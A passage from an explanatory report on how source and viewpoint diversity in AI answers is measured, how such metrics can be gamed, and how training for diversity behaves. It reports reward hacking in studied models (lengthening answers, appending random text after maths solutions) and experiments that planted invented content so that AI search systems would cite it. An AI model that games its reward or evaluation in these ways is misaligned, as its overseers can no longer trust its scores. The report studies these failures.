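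The researchers suggest that the summaries sound more confident than their sources justify. These figures can't show that, because they come from comparing the answers with text a model wrote from memory, not with the cited pages. A model might reasonably hedge less after looking something up. AI Overviews also come from a different model, so search isn't the only possible cause of the 60% difference.

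The study's comparison of answers with the pages they cite is better evidence. The researchers split 1,100 answers from each system into single statements and had a language model estimate how strongly each cited page supported them. They measured how unevenly each answer drew on its pages by averaging the differences between the pages' scores and their mean. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.5 and differ from it by an average of 0.2. The average difference would be 0 for an answer that used all its pages equally. It was 0.164 for GPT-4o mini with search and 0.177 for AI Overviews.

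In AI Overviews, the support scores of pages from forums and social media were 22 percentage points below the average for their answer. Pages of under 200 words were nearly 18 points below, while encyclopedias were 5 points above. An overview that cites both a Reddit thread and Wikipedia may contain little from the thread. GPT-4o mini didn't underuse forums, but it hardly ever cited them. The researchers did not check the support scores by hand, and a short page naturally contains less material for a summary.

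Answers also use pages they don't cite, and search logs may not show all of them. In the spring 2025 audit that found this gap for Perplexity, about 7% of GPT-4o's citations were to pages missing from its logs, so either the logs were incomplete or the model recalled the addresses from its training. A citation count can therefore understate the range of sources behind an answer, or overstate it when some cited pages contribute little.

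### Averages that hide a language or country

Suppose an assistant draws on 20 effective outlets in each of nine languages but only 3 in a tenth. Its average of 18.3 looks high, but people who use the tenth language get far less variety.

A similar problem affects which outlets people see. *Who Owns Digital News* found that when people asked AI systems questions in a country's national language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. A separate dataset collected with English questions showed no preference for state media, so an English-only audit would have missed this difference. In the Latin American audit, local users got fewer domestic outlets, and only a separate score for those users shows this.

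In national languages, state-controlled outlets received almost exactly the share of citations that their web traffic would predict, while commercial outlets with similar traffic received only 0.61 times their expected share. This doesn't necessarily mean the models are biased towards governments, and the study doesn't establish why commercial outlets were cited less than expected.

### When a low score is right

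Most diversity measures give a higher score for more viewpoints, which is a mistake when a question has a well-established answer. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) cites research finding that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. An answer that divided its space between the two sides in that proportion would have 1.14 effective viewpoints at order 1. An answer that divided its space equally would have 2, so the more misleading answer would get the higher score.

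Koehler tested whether such balance misleads people even when they know how many experts are on each side. In some of his experiments, everyone saw a table of how a real panel of economists had voted on a question, and some participants also read one comment from each side. Although they knew how Koehler had chosen the comments, these participants distinguished less clearly than those who saw only the table between issues on which the experts agreed and issues on which they were divided. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

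In *When fairness is flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2022) report three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian argument made people think that experts agreed less, even if they also read the consensus view. A possible remedy is to follow both views with a statement of where the weight of evidence lies, which made the effect disappear. Northwestern University (2022), where Rapp works, reports that emphasising the consensus reduced the weight participants gave to climate change deniers.

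A statement helped when Koehler's table did not, perhaps because readers find it easier to use a plain conclusion than to work one out from numbers, though the experiments also differed in topic and design. An AI answer that mentions a fringe position should probably state how little support that position has. A count of viewpoints would give the answer the same score with or without that statement.

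Models don't always drift into false balance when a user sounds sceptical. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that they didn't generally retreat from the scientific consensus. Llama 3.1 used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus when users expressed strong doubts about climate change. But its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker under the same pressure. It also became less firm about basic facts over five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change. Larger and newer models may behave differently.

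*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) argues that questions of value and questions of fact need different standards. People can reasonably disagree about whether a carbon tax is fair, so an answer should cover a range of views, but whether the planet is warming is a question of evidence. Even *DIVERGE* (2026), which proposes a way to make AI search more diverse, cautions against treating all viewpoints as equally reliable and suggests stronger filtering in areas such as health and law.

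Critics can reply that experts and authorities have also been wrong. Many geologists rejected continental drift for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912. Doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that bacteria were a major cause. An assistant that repeated only the consensus of the time would have left out both ideas. This is a good reason to keep minority positions easy to find, particularly while evidence is still coming in, but not to give them equal space, because most ideas that experts reject don't turn out to be right.

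Kirsten and colleagues judge answers by the valid knowledge they offer, which avoids some of this conflict. An answer that reaches one conclusion about global warming and supports it with thermometer records, ice cores and satellite data would score low on viewpoints but high on evidence. However, someone still has to decide what is valid, and a mistaken consensus could distort that decision too.

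### Which measures would catch which problem?

Each family of measures can catch some of these problems, but only if researchers collect more than a list of domains.

| Family of measures | What it can catch | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hill numbers | Copies of one report, if each report is one category | The text of the cited articles |
| Similarity-sensitive measures | Partial overlap between outlets, such as those with one owner | A similarity for each pair |
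| Concentration measures | Common ownership | A list of owners |
| Media pluralism scores | Assistants that favour their own company's sites, and false balance | A baseline or target to compare with |
| Viewpoint coverage | Many outlets with one viewpoint | A reference set of viewpoints |

Any of these diversity scores can reveal a poorly served language if researchers calculate it separately for each language. The scores can't identify AI-written pages, which requires a detection program such as Pangram. They also can't show how much of a cited page reached the answer, which requires comparing the two texts. Finding pages that an answer used but didn't cite requires complete search logs, which only the AI companies have.

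Whether a metric rewards false balance depends heavily on its family. Viewpoint coverage rewards an answer for presenting the rejected position if the reference set includes it. With RADio's Representation metric, researchers could instead set the target to the 97% to 3% split among climate scientists. An answer that matches this split then has a divergence of 0, while an evenly divided answer has a divergence of 0.24, so the proportional answer correctly scores better.

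## What happens if diversity becomes a target?

According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

So far, researchers have mostly used diversity scores to describe AI answers. But developers could train models to do well on a diversity benchmark, and regulators could limit how concentrated an assistant's citations may be. Publishers also try to get cited, and their efforts change what the scores measure.

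*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists four kinds of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant identified, all of which can affect diversity scores. A model at the top of a close ranking is probably ahead partly by luck (regressional failure). A score that works over the normal range can fail at the extreme, where the most varied answers may be gibberish (extremal). Answers with more outlets may tend to have more viewpoints, but adding outlets won't necessarily add viewpoints (causal). People with something to gain can also manipulate the score (adversarial).

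### One outlet becomes 31

Suppose a regulator capped the HHI of news citations at 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Assistant B gives 62 of its 100 citations to one outlet and 2 to each of 19 others, so its HHI of 3,920 exceeds the cap. The main outlet's owner then spreads the same articles over 31 sister domains, and B cites each domain twice. If each domain counts as a separate source, B's HHI falls to 200.

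| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Domains cited | 20 | 50 |
| Top-1 share | 62% | 2% |
| HHI | 3,920 | 200 |
| Gini | 0.57 | 0 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 5.95 | 50 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 2.55 | 50 |
| Effective number, order 2, with sister sites treated as identical | 2.55 | 2.55 |

All 50 domains now have a 2% share, so the HHI is 50 × 2², or 200. B passes easily, but its readers get the same articles as before.

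Only the last measure doesn't change. In the Leinster–Cobbold formula, a sister site's ordinariness is its own 2% share plus the 2% shares of the 30 sites identical to it. The total is 62%, the same as the original outlet's share.

This protection weakens quickly if the sister sites look different. The effective number rises to 3.15 if the similarity between them is 0.8, and to 5.67 if it is 0.42, the average that Matter and Widmer found for outlets with the same owner. An owner could lower the measured similarity by rewording the articles for each site, without doing any new reporting.

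Grouping domains by owner would also keep the HHI at 3,920, but only if the regulator knows who owns them. *Who Owns Digital News* identified an owner for about 36% of the news domains that AI systems cited. If the regulator could link a similar share of the 31 sister domains, say 11, B would still pass with an HHI of 640.

### Padding, lists and missing middles

Every family of measures has its own shortcuts:

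| Family | Ways to improve the score without improving the answers |
|---|---|
| Hill numbers | Cite many obscure outlets once each |
| Similarity-sensitive measures | Vary the style or language, or drop intermediate positions |
| Concentration measures | Split the main outlet, or, for the Gini, cite only a few outlets but equally often |
| Media pluralism scores | Cite local or public service media for trivial details |
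| Viewpoint coverage | List every position imaginable |

Dropping intermediate positions can raise a diversity score because some similarity-sensitive measures reward extremes. Suppose an assistant cites a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing paper equally often. The left-wing and right-wing papers have a dissimilarity of 1, and each has a dissimilarity of 0.5 to the centrist one. Rao's entropy is then 0.44. If the assistant stops citing the centrist paper and splits its citations equally between the other two, Rao's entropy rises to 0.50.

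Padding an answer with barely used citations is even easier. If an answer draws equally on three pages, citing seven more that it barely used raises the effective number of sources from 3 to 10. An auditor could weight each page by how much of the answer it supports. If the three main pages each support 30% of the answer and the other seven equally share the remaining 10%, the order-2 effective number is only 3.7. But this requires comparing the answer with every cited page, which is much more work than counting links.

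Lists can inflate a diversity score even when nobody intends it. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors about time from the 43 original *Artificial Hivemind* models, they found that one model had answered with brainstormed lists all 50 times. Its answers were 2.3% of the pool but supplied 36.8% of all the metaphors. The pool contained 144 different metaphors when that model was included and 78 when it was left out. A list may suit a user who wants to brainstorm, but a user who wanted one good metaphor would have to pick it out.

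### Training a model to cover more viewpoints

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) reports the most direct test of viewpoint coverage as a target. The researchers trained small models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for covering a reference set of viewpoints, 0.3 for keeping its viewpoints distinct, and 0.2 for following the required format. The reference viewpoints came from a dataset that a language model wrote and people reviewed.

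Fu and colleagues then tested the models on held-out questions from that dataset, and on a version of OvertonBench in which a language model replaced the human raters. The score on the first test is the average probability, estimated by another language model, that the answer implies a reference viewpoint.

| Model | Held-out questions | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
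| Qwen3-8B after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained model beat the far larger GPT-5.4 on questions like those it had trained on, but not on OvertonBench. It still did much better on OvertonBench than the untrained version with a prompt. Some of what it learned about presenting viewpoints was therefore general, and some was specific to the training dataset.

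When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for distinct viewpoints, the model's answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps. They describe this as reward hacking, because the model was raising its coverage with longer answers instead of adding meaningful viewpoints. Length stabilised when they restored the reward. But giving distinctness as much weight as coverage lowered the score on questions with five reference viewpoints from 54.6 to 43.7.

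The reward also fails to penalise a viewpoint that nobody holds, as long as it differs from the others in the answer. The researchers did not test this gap, which a validity score would close.

### Changing the judge's question

The OvertonBench results depend on a change that Fu and colleagues made to the judge's prompt. Under the original prompt, the judge predicts how well the whole answer represents one participant's view. Under the revised prompt, the judge decides whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's. They argue that the original prompt often favours an answer that takes one side over an answer that presents several. They call the new version an adjusted setting and don't present it as a replacement for the original definition.

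The reasoning is sound, because an Overton pluralistic answer doesn't have to read like any one person's opinion. The new prompt also partly protects against long lists, because a matching view gets a lower rating if it is buried in the answer.

But the new version is also easier to pass. The scores above can't be compared with the human ratings in the original study. Scoring the trained models under both prompts would show how much of their scores is due to the change, and ratings from participants would be even better.

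### Rewarding answers for being different

Other researchers reward a model for giving different answers to the same prompt. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked models 100 times each to recommend a city to visit. A model trained only on quality recommended Tokyo 97 times. When they also rewarded the average distance between the embeddings of the model's answers, 85 of the 100 recommendations were New Orleans or Asheville. Average distance can be high when answers form two widely separated clusters, which is also why dropping the centrist paper raised Rao's entropy.

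Their own method rewards the volume that the answers' embeddings span, which shrinks towards zero if the answers cluster. The model trained this way named 11 cities, with an effective number of 4.6 at order 1. The effective number was 3.0 for the model rewarded for average distance and 1.1 for the one rewarded for quality alone.

Chen and colleagues found clear reward hacking on school mathematics problems. They rewarded a model for a correct final answer and for diversity, and it learned to solve the problem and then add random text. When they counted diversity only to the extent that a response resembled the question, the model switched to adding text that was superficially related to the question. The problem disappeared when they used a reward model that judged the whole response, including the text after the answer.

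In a small check, people compared the diversity-trained model with an ordinary one on 18 prompts. Their average rating was 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means the diversity-trained model is clearly more varied. The automated judge, GPT-4o mini, gave an average rating of 0.67, but its ratings and the human ones correlated at only about 0.4 across prompts. The automated judge therefore seems adequate for comparing the two models overall, but much less reliable for any single prompt.

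*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer each prompt in six numbered roles. The reward for each answer was based on its distance from the most similar of the other five, which prevented the model from scoring well by producing two clusters of near-identical answers. An answer earned this reward only if its quality was above a floor set from the original model's answers to the same prompt. The training also penalised excessive length and switching languages, two easy ways to make answers look different.

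When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, up from 18. Its average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. A version trained on diversity alone had the highest diversity scores, but its accuracy collapsed when it answered in the different roles.

Even with the floor, the size of the improvement depends on the measure. On held-out prompts from the *Artificial Hivemind* dataset, average embedding distance, which is close to what the training rewarded, rose by 265%. The score from a separate classifier, trained to recognise whether two answers differ in meaning, rose by 18%. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the scales differ, but they suggest that much of the first increase was specific to embeddings. The floor also didn't always prevent a loss of quality. When the model reasoned before answering, its quality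 score on one creative writing benchmark fell from 4.90 to 3.39 as its diversity rose.

A new kind of sameness can replace the old one. In one example, the prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model gave six different titles, but four of them had "Night" or "Midnight" in the name: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

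### Does a better prompt produce better content?

A developer can raise a diversity score by changing the prompt, without training the model. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, across 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. It raised the participation ratio of the pooled answers, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary, from 13.8 to 44.8. The increase wasn't due to longer answers, because this prompt produced the shortest ones.

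The evidence that the ideas became more varied is weaker. A language model labelled each answer's main idea, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the labels don't show whether those answers contain original ideas or muddled ones. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so it is unclear whether readers would prefer the new metaphors.

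The prompts were still useful, since answers relied less on the most common idea. But a developer who reported only the participation ratio could claim to have tripled diversity, even though the number of ideas rose by at most about a fifth. The book reviews that Majer and colleagues studied had a similar gap between topics and perspectives, although asking models to write as different people widened the range of topics more than raising the temperature did.

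### Publishers who want to be cited

Publishers and brands also try to influence the citations that the scores count. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after the older practice of optimising pages for search engines. According to *Don't Measure Once*, AI companies don't offer an equivalent of Google's tool for monitoring search performance, so it is becoming standard to track how often and how prominently AI answers mention a brand.

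*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* provides evidence that such efforts can work. The researchers invented a concept that had never appeared online and published posts about it on public websites. Within seven days, eight of the ten AI search systems they tested had cited the posts. The researchers also paid a commercial service to promote an invented research topic, and one assistant cited the resulting material within an hour.

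These were easy cases, because no other pages about the invented concept competed with the posts. A campaign about vaccines or an election, for example, would face thousands of established sources. One purchase is too few to tell how often commercial services succeed, and the researchers did not study political influence campaigns. But such a campaign could use the same ordinary publishing accounts, and the results are a warning for subjects with little reliable material.

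A diversity target could make this problem worse. An assistant pushed to cite more outlets may accept unfamiliar ones, which gives anyone who wants to be cited a reason to create them. The number of sources would rise, but the new ones might be one company's marketing published under many names.

### Which defences work?

*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) cites formal work showing that a substitute measure can be immune to gaming only under very restrictive conditions. A realistic aim is therefore to make gaming the measure harder than improving the answers.

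**Using several measures at once** helps if they have different weaknesses. Splitting one outlet into several lowers the HHI by outlet but not the HHI by owner, and inventing viewpoints raises coverage but lowers validity. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, adding quality and diversity together made the result very sensitive to their weights, and a heavy weight on diversity damaged accuracy. Setting a minimum for each measure is safer than averaging them, because a high score on one then can't make up for a low score on another.

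*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) suggests that measuring more things helps only as long as a system does no more than shift its effort towards what is measured. A more capable system might also produce answers that are harder to assess, and could then weaken the evaluation faster than people improve it. The paper presents this as a conjecture, and the diversity experiments can't test it because their models are too small.

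**Human panels** are harder to fool with random text or a change of language than embeddings, but they are slow and expensive, and flattery or a confident tone can sway them. Language models are cheaper judges, but a model trained on a judge's ratings may learn the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. A sensible compromise is to use an automated judge during development and a new human panel for the results that count. Organisers would have to check that panel members aren't using language models themselves, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected their online workers were.

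**Undisclosed questions** prevent a developer from training on the test. The same guide recommends private test sets and regular replacement of the questions. Keeping questions private conflicts with the need to publish them, along with the reference sets, so that others can check a score. Auditors could publish questions only after retiring them. Secrecy does not prevent general tricks, such as listing every imaginable position, which a model will also do on questions it has never seen.

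**Quality floors** have the best experimental support, but they depend on how well quality is measured. Checking only the final answer let the mathematics model add nonsense after it. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gave the diversity reward only for correct solutions and capped it, so that increasingly unusual solutions couldn't keep raising the reward. For news and politics, the floor should require answers to be accurate and supported by the pages they cite.

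Ownership data are the most direct defence against sister domains, but a partial list achieves little, as the example of assistant B shows. Regulators could require news sites to declare their owners, and auditors could compare the text of articles to catch sites that don't. Neither measure would detect independent companies that all reword the same press release.

A different kind of target would avoid some of these problems. Most diversity rewards increase with diversity, so a model can always gain by making its answers more varied. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proposes training a model to stay close to a chosen mix of perspectives, so that expressing a rare view too often counts as an error, as does expressing it too rarely. This still requires someone to choose the mix. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the diversity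 bonus. Its model learns from a range of possible rewards, which represent uncertainty about what people want, and gives varied answers because any single one might be wrong. This approach works well for ambiguous requests, but it would bring in minority views only if the range of rewards included the preferences of people who hold them.

### Is a flawed target better than none?

Developers already train models towards targets, mostly based on which answers people prefer. Nie and colleagues cite several studies in which such training concentrated answers on fewer opinions or favoured majority views. If nobody sets a target for diversity, models will drift towards whatever the existing targets reward.

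The experiments also give some reason for optimism. Fu and colleagues' models improved on a benchmark they hadn't trained on, and people noticed the greater variety in Chen and colleagues' answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* that rewarding diversity and quality together also produced better answers, because the model explored more possibilities during training. That result may not generalize. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, training Qwen3-8B with this method did not raise its average accuracy (57.9% or 62.7%, depending on the training data, compared with 62.9% before).

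The case for a target is therefore fairly good in training, where developers can watch for gaming, change the reward and discard a model that goes wrong. Most of the reward hacking described here was discovered this way. The case is much weaker for a legal limit based on one index. A law is slow to change, the companies it covers have money at stake, and a regulator that sees only citation counts couldn't tell 31 new outlets from one outlet with 31 names. Regulators could start by requiring companies to publish several measures, along with the answers used to calculate them, and wait to set fixed limits until they know how companies and publishers respond.
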